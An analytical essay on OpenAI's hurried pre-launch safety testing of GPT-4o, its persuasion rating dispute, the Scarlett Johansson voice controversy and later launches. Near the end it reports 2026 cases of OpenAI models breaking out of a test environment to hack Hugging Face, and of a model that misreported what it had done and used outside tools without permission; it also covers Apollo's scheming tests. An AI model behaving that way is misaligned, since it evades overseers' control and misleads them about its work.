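OpenAI tested GPT-4o's hacking skills with 172 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. The model had standard hacking tools and ten attempts at each challenge. It solved 19% of the high-school-level challenges, none of the college-level ones and 1% of the professional-level ones. It often started with a sensible strategy but failed to switch to another when the first didn't work.

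GPT-4o scored poorly, but the test doesn't quite measure what the rating is based on. Under the framework OpenAI used at the time, a model reaches medium when it makes human attackers much more productive, for example by doubling their speed on important tasks. GPT-4o worked alone in the challenges. A model that fails four out of five high-school exercises is unlikely to double a professional's speed, so the low rating is probably right, though the card includes no direct measurement of how much GPT-4o helps human attackers.

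In the biological test, experts and novices answered questions about every stage of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to releasing the agent. They were randomly assigned to get help from the internet, GPT-4o or a special version of GPT-4o that didn't refuse dangerous questions. OpenAI concluded that the model didn't help enough to reach medium risk, and showed the pass rates in a graph without discussing them.

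On the day the card came out, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote on the forum LessWrong that the same graph showed GPT-4o "clearly boosts users on biological threat creation tasks". He was also puzzled that novices scored about as well as experts, which may mean that the questions didn't demand much expertise. The framework sets the medium level at "meaningfully improved assistance" for experts, so a clear boost could have justified a medium rating. That rating wouldn't have affected the release, because GPT-4o's overall rating was already medium.

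GPT-4o did worst at acting on its own. OpenAI gave it tasks that a model would need to master to copy itself or acquire resources, such as using a cloud account to set up and run another language model. It completed none of them in 100 trials, though it managed individual steps such as logging into a virtual machine. It also failed all ten trials of machine learning engineering tasks from METR.

A few attempts at the autonomy tasks passed OpenAI's automated grader, but people who checked them by hand found that the model hadn't done the task. In one case it had started a web server but never got it to run a language model. The complaint that staff had no time to double-check their work therefore deserves attention. These grading errors would have made GPT-4o look more dangerous than it was, but a hurried team could just as easily miss errors that make a model look safer than it is.

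### METR and Apollo Research

METR later tested GPT-4o's autonomy without the May deadline. It built a simple agent on the model, gave it tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general research, and compared it with people working under time limits. According to the card, METR found no significant increase in these abilities over GPT-4. METR's own report, as quoted by a commenter under Stein-Perlman's post, sounds slightly less reassuring. It says GPT-4o "appeared more capable" than GPT-4 Turbo, though the difference may have been too small to be statistically significant. METR's *Evaluation reports* dates the report to 7 August, the day before the card, and says METR takes no payment for this work.

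Apollo tested GPT-4o for the abilities a model would need for "scheming", which it defines as gaming human oversight to reach a goal. In 14 tasks, GPT-4o was good at answering questions about what other people believe but poor at using that kind of reasoning when it had to act. Apollo thought it unlikely that the model was capable of catastrophic scheming.

Both assessments support OpenAI's low rating for autonomy, and they are the best evidence that haste didn't distort that rating. They provide little evidence about biological threats and none about whether GPT-4o could change people's political opinions. They also came too late to stop the release. Stein-Perlman called them "better than nothing" but thought that testing before release would have been much better. OpenAI has since moved toward earlier testing. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) and Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations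 (for OpenAI’s system card)* both describe tests of GPT-5 before its release.

The card also exists in two versions with the same date, and some of their figures differ. The web version from OpenAI gives the number of tasks METR used as 77, while the PDF gives 86. The more important difference is in a test of whether the model avoided unsafe answers, where the web version gives success rates of 99% for text and 100% for audio, and the PDF gives 95% and 93%. Stein-Perlman quoted the 77-task figure on the day of publication, so the PDF probably includes later corrections. These differences don't change the four ratings, but they are a reason not to rely too heavily on any single figure in the card.

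### How persuasive was GPT-4o?

GPT-4o scored above low in only one category, persuasion, and only barely. OpenAI says it used "pre-registered thresholds", meaning it decided what would count as low or medium before it had the results. This is useful when a launch is days away, because nobody can quietly change the thresholds after seeing an inconvenient score. But the card doesn't give the thresholds, so outsiders can't repeat the classification.

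In the text study, people read articles by GPT-4o or talked to a GPT-4o chatbot about political topics, including abortion, immigration and the minimum wage. OpenAI compared the change in their opinions with the effect of articles by professional writers. The AI text was not more persuasive than the human text overall, but it was in three of twelve comparisons. The twelve comparisons probably covered the three topics, each argued from a liberal and a conservative side, in both article and chatbot form.

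GPT-4o's three wins out of twelve are hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted as a win. If any larger effect counted and the AI and human texts were equally persuasive, the AI should have won about six times, so three would suggest that it was slightly weaker. If only statistically significant differences counted, chance would produce fewer than one win on average, so three would be a lot. Either way, GPT-4o was close to a professional writer in persuasiveness. The framework's example of medium persuasiveness is an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, so a borderline medium rating seems about right.

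More than 3,800 people in US states without close Senate races took part in the voice study. OpenAI presumably chose those states to avoid influencing a real election. Participants either listened to a recording of GPT-4o or a human, or had a conversation with one of them, and OpenAI measured how much their hypothetical party preferences changed.

| Format | Effect of the AI | Effect of the human | AI as a share of human | AI one week later | Human one week later |
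|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio clip | 6.08% | 7.82% | 78% | −0.72% | 1.19% |
| Conversation | 5.74% | 8.85% | 65% | 0.82% | 1.78% |

OpenAI rated the voice version low because it was less persuasive than a person in both formats. Most of the effect had also gone after a week, for the human speakers as well as the AI. (The negative figure means that opinions had ended up slightly on the other side, which is probably noise.)

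The voice study can't have fitted into the one week of tests before the launch, because participants had to answer again a week after taking part. OpenAI must have begun it earlier, on an unfinished version, or finished it after 13 May. It probably finished after that date, since the company says it "updated the study methodology" for voice, which suggests that the text study came first. That wouldn't have been improper, because the voice feature wasn't out yet. But the largest and most reassuring persuasion study in the card therefore probably played no part in the decision to release GPT-4o in May.

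### The dispute over a "high" rating

According to a source quoted by Kahn and colleagues, an OpenAI safety researcher discovered after the launch that GPT-4o seemed to exceed the company's persuasion threshold, and told others that its risk might actually be "high". OpenAI accepted that later tests produced higher ratings, but said these came from a methodological flaw in the tests and didn't reflect the model's real risk.

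A "high" rating that held after safeguards would have barred release. The framework includes a worked example of a "high" finding for persuasion. The Preparedness team proposes safeguards, the Safety Advisory Group and the leadership agree to them, more tests show that they lower the risk to medium, and an outside audit confirms this before the model is released. With GPT-4o, by contrast, OpenAI would have had to restrict or repair a model that millions of people were already using, which gave it a strong reason to hope that the new result was wrong.

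OpenAI is probably right that GPT-4o didn't deserve a "high" rating as the framework defines it. That level requires a model to be as persuasive as someone who can change opinion across a whole country, and GPT-4o was barely as persuasive as newspaper articles. But it is hard to see how a survey could measure that level of persuasion. OpenAI must have used a simpler measure, such as a certain shift in opinion, which a model could achieve without being able to change opinion across a country. The researcher could therefore have been right about GPT-4o's score even if OpenAI was right about the danger it posed.

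A model can score higher in later tests because people get better at drawing out what it can do. Stein-Perlman had already wondered whether better prompting would have raised GPT-4o's persuasion results. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI treats any one-time test of a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". The later result therefore doesn't show that haste spoiled the original tests, because an unhurried team could also have got the lower score.

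But outsiders can't check OpenAI's explanation. Kahn and colleagues don't report what the flaw was, and the card's section on persuasion doesn't mention the higher scores, though OpenAI may not have known of them in August. Almost every study of persuasion has flaws, and a company will look harder for them when it dislikes the result. It would be useful to know whether anyone at OpenAI examined the tests behind the medium rating just as closely.

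OpenAI could settle most of this by publishing the design and results of the later tests, the version of the model tested, the thresholds it had set in advance and a description of the flaw. The version matters because a "high" score for a model without safeguards would not by itself have barred OpenAI from releasing the model with them. Someone, ideally outside the company, would then need to repeat the test with the flaw corrected. OpenAI promised something similar in its 2023 framework, under which qualified third parties would audit the ratings by reproducing the results or reviewing the methods, but METR and Apollo did not do that for persuasion.

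The dispute is very unlikely to have influenced the resignations. The researcher made the discovery after the launch, and Sutskever and Leike announced their departures the day after the launch.

### Why OpenAI stopped rating persuasion

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under the Preparedness Framework. Its main reason was that the framework covers only severe harm and persuasion didn't fit the definition, which is thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It also argued that many of the problems need solutions across society. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

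The argument about severity is reasonable, but it would have been just as reasonable in 2023. The original framework also covered only catastrophic harm and used the same figure of hundreds of billions of dollars, yet OpenAI included persuasion because a persuasive model "could dramatically affect elections". The definition of harm had hardly changed, so the main change was in OpenAI's judgment of whether persuasion met it.

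Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that outside experts disagreed about the decision. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their models were "inching up" on them. Her concern fits GPT-4o, which had risen above the low level only in persuasion. But an AI safety researcher thought usage rules were a sensible way to handle the risk, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release. The trouble over GPT-4o's rating supports that point, because if OpenAI's own staff couldn't agree on whether a score was real, the category was not working well as a condition for release.

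OpenAI also dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, saying they had played no operational part in its Preparedness work. Stein-Perlman had made the same criticism of the GPT-4o card eight months earlier, writing that the medium thresholds "don't matter at all". GPT-4o "marginally" crossed the medium threshold in May 2024, but this therefore had no practical consequences. The only threshold that mattered for its release was "high".

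### A safe model and a sound process

A rushed process doesn't show that a model is unsafe. Most of GPT-4o's published scores were well below the "high" risk level. Nothing in the system card suggests that a few more weeks of testing would have changed the decision to release it, unless the disputed persuasion result was right.

But a harmless model doesn't show that the process was sound, either. Suppose, using invented figures, that there was a 2% chance before testing that GPT-4o was dangerous. A careful set of tests might catch 95% of dangerous models and a rushed set only half, with neither ever failing a safe model. The chance that a model is dangerous would then be about 0.1% if it passed the careful tests and about 1% if it passed the rushed ones. Either way the release would almost certainly go well, so a good outcome is very weak evidence of which kind of test OpenAI ran.

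The difference is much larger for a more capable model. If the chance of danger before testing were 30%, passing the careful tests would reduce it to about 2%, while passing the rushed ones would leave it at about 18%. Saunders had this risk in mind when he worried that OpenAI would get used to hurried testing.

Even careful tests may miss some of a model's abilities. The US and UK government AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's reasoning model o1 later in 2024 and called their results "a partial assessment" of its abilities at one point in time (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). METR found that the preview version of o1 did no better than the best public model it had tested, but couldn't confidently set an upper limit on the preview model's abilities.

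OpenAI's argument that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely is especially weak for persuasion, because a user whose opinion has shifted a little has no reason to report it. The argument also depends on which harms the company counts. During early testing, OpenAI noticed people talking to GPT-4o as if they had a bond with it, saying things such as "This is our last day together." The system card describes these cases as apparently benign and promises more research on emotional reliance, which the Preparedness Framework had no rating for.

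A more direct way to judge the rushed tests would be to run the same week-long procedure on a model known to be dangerous, such as one trained to manipulate people, and see whether the model fails. Leike and Sutskever's team had planned to check its own methods in a similar way.

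## The Scarlett Johansson dispute and the delayed voice feature

The rushed tests stayed secret until July, but another problem with the launch became public within a week. On 20 May the actress Scarlett Johansson accused OpenAI of giving ChatGPT a voice "eerily similar" to hers after she had refused to provide her own. Many people read her complaint together with Leike's thread, posted three days earlier.

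Johansson's accusation was plausible largely because of the film *Her* (2013), in which she voiced an AI system whose user falls in love with it. Altman had called *Her* his favorite film about AI, and on the day of the GPT-4o demonstration he posted only the word "her" on X.

### Two accounts of the same events

OpenAI gave its version in *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), which it published on 19 May and expanded three days later. Its casting team put out a call for actors on 10 May 2023 and received more than 400 submissions in under a week. The team picked 14 actors, cut the list further and presented its favorites to OpenAI, where an internal team chose five. The five recorded their voices in San Francisco in June and July.

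On 11 September Altman spoke to Johansson about becoming a sixth voice. She declined a week later through her agent, and on 25 September OpenAI released the five voices it had, including Sky. Altman contacted her team again on 10 May 2024 to tell them about the coming launch and ask whether she might reconsider. OpenAI began discussing her concerns about Sky with her team on 15 May and paused the voice on 19 May.

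In a statement reported in NPR's *Scarlett Johansson says she is 'shocked, angered' over new ChatGPT voice* (2024), Johansson said Altman had told her that her voice would be "comforting to people" who felt uneasy about AI, and that she had declined for personal reasons. When she heard the demonstration, she thought the voice sounded so much like hers that her closest friends could not tell the difference. Her lawyers then sent two letters asking OpenAI to explain exactly how it had made the voice.

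| Point | OpenAI's account | Johansson's account |
|---|---|---|
| The offer in September 2023 | To become a sixth voice, beside Sky and four others | To be the voice of the "ChatGPT 4.0" system |
| The last approach | 10 May 2024, three days before the demonstration | Two days before the demonstration |
| The likeness | Never intended | Altman hinted with his post that it was deliberate |
| The pause | Out of respect for Johansson | OpenAI agreed "reluctantly" after her lawyers wrote |

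The disagreement about the date of OpenAI's last approach is trivial. Since 10 May was a Friday, Johansson may have heard from her agent a day late. On either date, she had almost no time to answer before OpenAI demonstrated the product on Monday.

What Altman offered Johansson in September matters more. If he wanted her as a sixth voice, OpenAI already had a finished set of five when she refused and did not need a replacement. If he wanted her to be the voice of the whole system, Sky looks more like a substitute for her. OpenAI's version, that she would have been the sixth voice, fits the dates better because the actors had finished recording by the end of July. But Altman may well have described the job to a film star in grander terms than his staff would have.

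Johansson also wrote as if Sky were new in May 2024, when it had been in ChatGPT for almost eight months. The mistake is understandable because the Sky in the demonstration differed from the one in the app. App users still had the voice from autumn 2023, according to The Decoder's *Apparently, OpenAI didn't do anything wrong regarding Scarlett Johansson's voice* (2024). In the demonstration, GPT-4o produced the speech itself, so it sounded much more like the character in the film.

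### Did OpenAI copy the voice?

OpenAI almost certainly didn't make Sky from recordings of Johansson. The best evidence is The Washington Post's investigation *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show* (22 May 2024). The Post saw casting documents, interviewed people involved in the casting and listened to short recordings of the Sky actress's first voice test, in which her natural voice sounded identical to Sky. OpenAI had hired the actress in June 2023, about three months before Altman spoke to Johansson.

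The casting flier called for nonunion actors who sounded between 25 and 45, with "warm, engaging [and] charismatic" voices. The actress's agent said OpenAI never mentioned Johansson or *Her* to her client. The actress, who remained anonymous, said in a statement that the backlash sometimes felt personal because the voice was just her natural one, and that people who knew her well had never compared her to Johansson.

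OpenAI supplied the documents, so it could have left out embarrassing ones. The actress also had a financial interest, since OpenAI says it pays its voice actors for as long as it uses their voices. But neither problem accounts for the result of the voice test. If the actress sounds like Sky when she speaks normally, OpenAI didn't need to copy anyone else.

At NPR's request, researchers at Arizona State University used several AI models to measure how closely the voices of about 600 professional actresses resembled Sky's in OpenAI's May demonstrations. Johansson's voice was closer to Sky's than 98% of the others were, according to NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024). But the models often rated Anne Hathaway's and Keri Russell's voices as even closer.

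The researchers also estimated the length of the vocal tract that would produce each voice and got identical results for Sky and Johansson. But Sky's pitch was slightly higher, and Johansson's voice was a little breathier. Visar Berisha, who led the work, concluded that the voices were "similar but likely not identical". A synthetic media expert found no match between them, according to IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match* (2024).

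Johansson doesn't seem to have sued, so no court has tested any of this. She had taken another AI company, the startup Lisa AI, to court in late 2023, accusing it of using her name and image in an advertisement. Her lawyers may have thought the casting records made the case against OpenAI too weak, or the two sides may have settled privately. Berger (2024) reports in *Black Widow Scarlett Johansson bites back* that in July 2024 she was still angry enough to agree that Altman would make a good Marvel villain, "maybe with a robotic arm".

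### Did OpenAI choose or promote Sky for the likeness?

The Washington Post quoted Mitch Glazier, head of the Recording Industry Association of America, as saying that Johansson might have a strong case. He compared it to the singer Bette Midler's case against Ford. Midler refused to sing in Ford's advertisements in the 1980s, so the company hired an impersonator, and an appeals court ruled for Midler.

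Ford looked for an imitator because Midler had said no, whereas OpenAI hired the Sky actress before it asked Johansson, so hiring her can't have been a response to Johansson's refusal. OpenAI could still have wanted a voice like the one in *Her* from the start, and approached Johansson later hoping to get the original.

There is no direct evidence that OpenAI deliberately imitated Johansson's voice. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behavior, said Murati was the sole decision-maker on the voices and that Altman was travelling during much of the casting. Murati told NPR that she had to listen to Johansson's voice after people began comparing the two. But NPR later noted that nobody outside the company knows whether Altman privately suggested Johansson as a model to those in charge of casting.

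The voice analysis doesn't settle the matter either, because a resemblance this strong could easily be an accident. A voice picked at random would have any particular actress among its closest 2% only about one time in 50. But OpenAI picked five voices and wanted warm, charismatic ones, which makes a likeness to a film star more probable. People would also have noticed if Sky had sounded like any of several dozen other stars.

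Altman's promotion of Sky is much harder to defend. He may have meant only that talking to a computer now felt like the film, not that Sky sounded like its star. But he had approached Johansson about her voice three days earlier, and he could hardly have expected people to think of the film without thinking of her. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, told The Washington Post that Altman's post and his two approaches to Johansson would count against OpenAI. The company would have to explain why it was still asking for Johansson if it had never wanted a voice like hers.

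OpenAI may have had an innocent reason, such as wanting a celebrity's name as well as a pleasant voice, but the timing suggests a more specific motive. Johansson could not have recorded a new voice between Friday and Monday, so Altman can't have wanted her for the demonstration. He may have hoped for at least a friendly conversation with her before the public heard Sky's flirtatious replies, in case she objected. If so, he knew there was a risk and went ahead before she had replied.

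### Did OpenAI act with care?

When OpenAI first released the voices in September 2023, a Washington Post article said Sky sounded "somewhat similar" to Johansson in *Her*, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). The company had more than seven months to notice the likeness, and it knew that she had refused to take part. It still chose Sky over four other voices for its most widely watched demonstration of the year.

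A commentary from CASMI, Northwestern University's center for the safety of machine intelligence, argued that using a voice so similar to Johansson's without her consent was wrong, however OpenAI had obtained it. This goes too far, because a working actress should be able to sell her own voice even if it resembles a famous one. Ben Parry, an AI researcher outside OpenAI, made a similar point on the company's developer forum when OpenAI withdrew Sky. He thought removing a voice over a subjective similarity set a dangerous precedent (Jones, 2024, *Developers criticize OpenAI for disabling the AI voice for ChatGPT*). OpenAI could have respected both women by keeping Sky in the app, using another voice on stage and leaving the film out of its publicity.

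OpenAI's first explanation, a post on 19 May, described the casting in detail but left out Altman's approaches to Johansson. Johansson disclosed them the next day, and OpenAI added them to its timeline on 22 May. Altman apologised to her because the company "didn't communicate better". The omission did OpenAI a lot of harm, because the true order of events mostly favoured the company and would have been more convincing if OpenAI had disclosed it first.

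The technical safeguards for the voice feature would not have prevented the dispute. From the first day, OpenAI planned to limit GPT-4o to a few preset voices so that it couldn't imitate strangers, and Sky was one of those presets. The safeguard could keep the model to its approved voices, but people still had to decide whether any of those voices sounded too much like someone else's.

### What the dispute can show about the resignations

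The dispute can't have caused the resignations. Sutskever and Leike announced their departures on 14 May. OpenAI says its talks with Johansson's team about Sky began on 15 May, and she went public on 20 May. Leike may have heard about her September refusal from colleagues, but he never mentioned it.

The dispute also differed in subject from the safety resignations. Johansson complained about consent and the use of a person's likeness, not about the control of advanced AI, and neither the Superalignment team nor the Preparedness team is known to have had any part in choosing voices. How a company treats an actress's rights does not necessarily show how carefully it handles dangerous models.

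OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May while a question to Johansson was still unanswered and, reportedly, while some test results were still unverified. This similarity slightly supports the shared-cause reading. But the resemblance is loose, because OpenAI needed time to complete the tests, whereas it could have quickly avoided the trouble over Sky by selecting another voice.

The dispute bears more directly on Altman's candor, which the old board had complained about. It came too late to affect Sutskever's opinion of him, which was already settled in 2023. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, announced her departure from OpenAI on 22 May, at the height of the argument over Sky. The complaint Goldman quoted from her was about companies that sow division among their critics, not about the voice.

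### How the press joined the two stories

The dispute was unrelated to the resignations, but it changed how people understood them. Reporters had already linked the departures to OpenAI's products because Leike had written that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Johansson's complaint gave them a specific product and a famous victim to write about.

Gerut (2024) wrote on 20 May in *Scarlett Johansson said she was forced to hire legal counsel* that OpenAI had gone ahead with "essentially her vocal clone". In the next sentence, Gerut noted that Johansson's statement had come just days after Leike's resignation, then gave his line about safety and products. Gerut didn't claim that one event had led to the other, but a reader could easily take them as two examples of the same misconduct.

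*OpenAI loses its voice*, published that day in the newsletter Platformer, went further. It presented the loss of the Superalignment team and the treatment of Johansson as part of the same story about "winning at all costs" since Altman's return as chief executive. The article acknowledged that Johansson's experience might not have been the most important thing to happen at OpenAI that week. But it assumed that Altman had asked for her voice, been refused and then used the closest imitation he could get. Two days later, casting records showed that events had not happened in that order.

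Sherwood News made the connection most explicitly. After quoting Leike on "shiny products", it suggested he might have meant products like the "Scarlett Johansson-sounding voice assistant". This is a poor guess, because Leike was describing a decline over several years. It shows how a complaint about OpenAI's general priorities could turn into one about a single voice assistant.

Other coverage more reasonably linked the events through Altman's credibility. Axios' *Scarlett Johansson scandal puts OpenAI's Sam Altman back in the hot seat* (2024) discussed the dispute alongside the missing computing power and the exit agreements. Critics who had been puzzled when the old board accused Altman of a lack of candor were now saying, "Oh, this is what you were talking about." That argument doesn't depend on whether OpenAI copied the voice, because the company's first explanation left out Altman's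 approaches to Johansson.

On 23 May Goldman included the Sky accusations in a "laundry list of PR problems" for Altman, along with the treatment of former employees and the broken promise to the Superalignment team. Goldman acknowledged that Altman's direct part in the departures was unclear, but found it hard to imagine that the tone he set had nothing to do with them. By then some of the press had changed its mind about the voice. The Decoder added an update that day calling the harsh criticism of OpenAI inappropriate given the facts.

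These articles are a handful of examples from a week of heavy coverage, so they can't show what most readers believed. They show that the launch and the resignations seemed more closely connected after 20 May than before, although nobody had learned anything new about why Sutskever and Leike left. Remembering that week as a single scandal is therefore weak evidence that the events were connected.

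### The delay of Advanced Voice Mode

OpenAI then held back the voice feature, its most popular new feature, for months. This is evidence in OpenAI's favor, because a company that always put products ahead of safety would have released it as soon as it worked.

When the company promised the feature at the launch, it said that it still had to work on technical infrastructure, usability and safety before it could release the audio functions. On 25 June it postponed the first release, planned for a small group of ChatGPT Plus subscribers late that month, by another month. The full statement, printed in 9to5Google's *ChatGPT’s upgraded Voice Mode is being delayed* (2024), gave three examples of the remaining work:

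- improving the model's ability to detect and refuse certain content;
- improving the experience of using it;
- preparing the infrastructure to serve millions of people with real-time replies.

Only the first of these is clearly about safety. OpenAI also said the exact dates depended on meeting its "high safety and reliability bar", which again combined safety with ordinary engineering. It didn't say which task was taking longest.

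Some reports presented the delay as more of a safety decision than the statement did. Bloomberg's *OpenAI delays advanced voice feature for ChatGPT* quoted all three tasks, but the South China Morning Post reprinted it under a summary that mentioned only "safety issues". A month later, The Decoder's *OpenAI begins alpha testing new AI voice feature for ChatGPT Plus* attributed the delay to "security reasons".

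The small group got Advanced Voice Mode on 30 July, 11 weeks after the demonstration. Axios (2024) reported that OpenAI had done more safety testing of the voice features, including tests by its outside red teamers. The model spoke in four preset voices, none of them Sky, and OpenAI had added systems to block any other voice.

On 24 September, 19 weeks after the demonstration, OpenAI began giving the feature to all subscribers to its Plus and Team plans. The rollout started in the United States, according to VentureBeat, and added five voices to the existing four. Subscribers in the European Union, the United Kingdom and four other European countries had to wait, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of Advanced Voice to All Plus and Team Subscribers*. Murati, who had introduced the feature on stage in May, announced her resignation days after the wider release began (Lazzaro, 2024,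 *The furious pace of AI model releases underscores AI’s rapid progress*).

The delay probably hurt OpenAI. Bloomberg called it a possible setback for a company trying to stay ahead of a growing number of rivals, and subscribers had been waiting for the feature since May. But the safety work was genuine, since the model became much better at refusing to identify speakers by their voices during outside testing.

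OpenAI is unlikely to have invented the safety work just to look careful after Leike's criticism and the dispute over Sky, since it had listed safety among the remaining tasks on 13 May, before either of them. Both had damaged its reputation by June, though, and may have made its managers more cautious.

The delay is fairly weak evidence against Leike's claim that OpenAI put products ahead of safety. If OpenAI's servers weren't ready for millions of real-time conversations in June, the extra safety work would not have delayed the launch any further. To judge whether safety came first, outsiders would need to know whether OpenAI held back an otherwise ready feature because the model still failed to refuse the wrong requests, and OpenAI has not said that it did.

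Delaying the voice feature was also easier because OpenAI had already gained much of the benefit from demonstrating it. The demonstration drew attention away from Google, and one analysis cited by Platformer estimated that revenue from OpenAI's mobile app rose 22% that day, although the new voice wasn't available to anyone. OpenAI had set the late June target itself, and no rival had a conference the next day. It had kept to its date in May, when Google's conference was a day later.

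## GPT-4o compared with OpenAI's other launches

The Preparedness team had one week to test GPT-4o. If OpenAI usually allowed much longer, the May 2024 launch was exceptional and gave safety staff a specific reason to object. If OpenAI often hurried its tests, the launch was one example of a lasting problem, which fits better with the launch and the resignations sharing a cause than with the launch triggering the resignations.

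### From months to days

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It then tested the model, attacked it and improved its safeguards until the release on 14 March 2023, about seven months later, though press accounts usually say six. The Financial Times (2023) reported in April that many outside testers thought the assessment had been rigorous. A researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations was at first surprised by how detailed GPT-4's advice on cyberattacks was, but she and other security testers found that its answers became considerably safer during testing.

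The six-month figure for GPT-4 covers everything OpenAI did to the model after training, while the one-week figure for GPT-4o covers only the Preparedness team's last round of evaluations, so the two aren't directly comparable. The closest GPT-4o equivalent to the six months is the ten weeks of external red teaming before the launch. By that measure, the time fell by about two thirds, from roughly 30 weeks to ten. OpenAI hasn't said how long its final checks on GPT-4 took, and the Preparedness Framework didn't exist at the time.

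GPT-4 also needed more testing because it was a much bigger advance on its predecessor than GPT-4o was. OpenAI wasn't consistently careful with GPT-4, as Microsoft's early deployment in India showed.

The next disputed launch was o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI unveiled on 12 September 2024. A source told Kahn and colleagues that some staff thought it performed too inconsistently and wasn't safe enough to release. Altman reportedly pushed to release the model almost as soon as it was trained, largely to impress investors in a funding round that would value the company at $150 billion. Many of the teams under Murati objected, without success. The team that fine-tunes models to be more helpful and safer was still working on o1 after the launch, though OpenAI normally finishes that work beforehand.

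That last detail is less damning than it sounds, because OpenAI had released only a "preview" and a smaller version of o1. Two directors on the board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, said the release "demonstrated rigorous evaluations", though they were responsible for overseeing the process they were defending. The account also doesn't give the number of days spent testing o1, so it is evidence of pressure to launch but not of shorter testing. Murati had reportedly refused to move the launch date in May, but in September her own teams objected, which suggests that the pressure didn't come mainly from her.

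On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025) and said the change affected both staff and outside groups. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* quoted one of them, who was familiar with the testing of the forthcoming o3 model, as saying, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important". It added that some testers might get less than a week with o3.

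Another of the newspaper's sources said testers had found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months of testing. If so, a one-week test can miss things that a longer one would find. This is a bigger worry for o3 than for GPT-4o, because o3 was a stronger reasoning model and researchers had less experience with anything like it.

| Launch | Reported time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
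| GPT-4, March 2023 | Six to seven months | All testing and improvement after training |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | About ten weeks | External red teaming before the launch |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One week, or nine days | Final evaluations |
| o1, September 2024 | Not reported | Staff complained of an early release |
| o3, April 2025 | Days | Access for staff and outside testers |

OpenAI was also late with its safety reports. GPT-4o's system card came 87 days after the presentation. OpenAI then launched Deep Research in February 2025 and GPT-4.1 that April before publishing a safety report on either, according to Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* (2025). A late report stops outsiders from checking the tests at launch, when it matters most, though it doesn't prove that the tests themselves were late or poor.

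This trend is based on only four models, and they aren't a random sample. Unhappy employees tell reporters about chaotic launches, while tests that take as long as planned rarely get coverage. Test periods for most of OpenAI's other products, including GPT-4 Turbo, aren't public. On this limited evidence, GPT-4o looks like an early example of a practice that became more common.

But that is only clear in hindsight. In May 2024, OpenAI's safety staff could compare GPT-4o with GPT-4, which had been tested for much longer, but not with o1 or o3, which had not yet been released. The rushed week may well have looked to them like a break with past practice, the sort of change people resign over. The later launches are good evidence of the company's priorities, but much weaker evidence of how GPT-4o appeared to Leike at the time.

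### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI says it needs less time because it has automated many of the tests. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published a few days after the Financial Times report, the company wrote that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so its evaluations had to keep up. It had built a growing set of automated tests, and experts would still do "deep dives" to check that those tests measured the right things.

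This answer is reasonable for some kinds of tests. A computer can run thousands of hacking challenges overnight and check whether the model found the hidden text. If OpenAI runs the same tests on every version of a model, the final round may only confirm what the team already knows.

Automation helps much less when the test depends on people. OpenAI's study of GPT-4o's spoken persuasion needed a follow-up after a week, and faster computers couldn't have shortened that wait. Experts and novices also need time to work through the stages of a biological threat. Automated grading makes mistakes too, as it did with GPT-4o's autonomy tasks. Nor does automation justify giving less time to outside groups, who bring their own methods.

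In the same document, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed and to announce any adjustment publicly. These conditions are sensible, and the clause covers safeguards rather than test periods, but OpenAI openly acknowledged that competitors' releases can affect its safety rules.

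### Launches that OpenAI put off

OpenAI has also delayed products for safety, sometimes within months of rushing others. In July 2025 Altman postponed a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) anyone could download. In a post quoted in Samaa TV's *OpenAI shocks developers with surprise delay of open model*, he said the company needed time to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas", and pointed out that it couldn't take the weights back once they were out. GPT-4o ran on OpenAI's own servers, so the company could change or withdraw it after launch. That is a fair reason to accept less testing beforehand, provided someone keeps testing afterwards and acts on what they find.

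The examples from 2026 are more dramatic. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). WIRED reported in August that staff blamed the security failure on pressure to ship products.

OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities. The company expanded its safety testing and stopped internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). GPT-4o's hacking abilities were far below that level.

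The best counterexample is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI planned to launch in October 2026. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release, and the company confirmed it the same day. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse than the previous version in two respects. It wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

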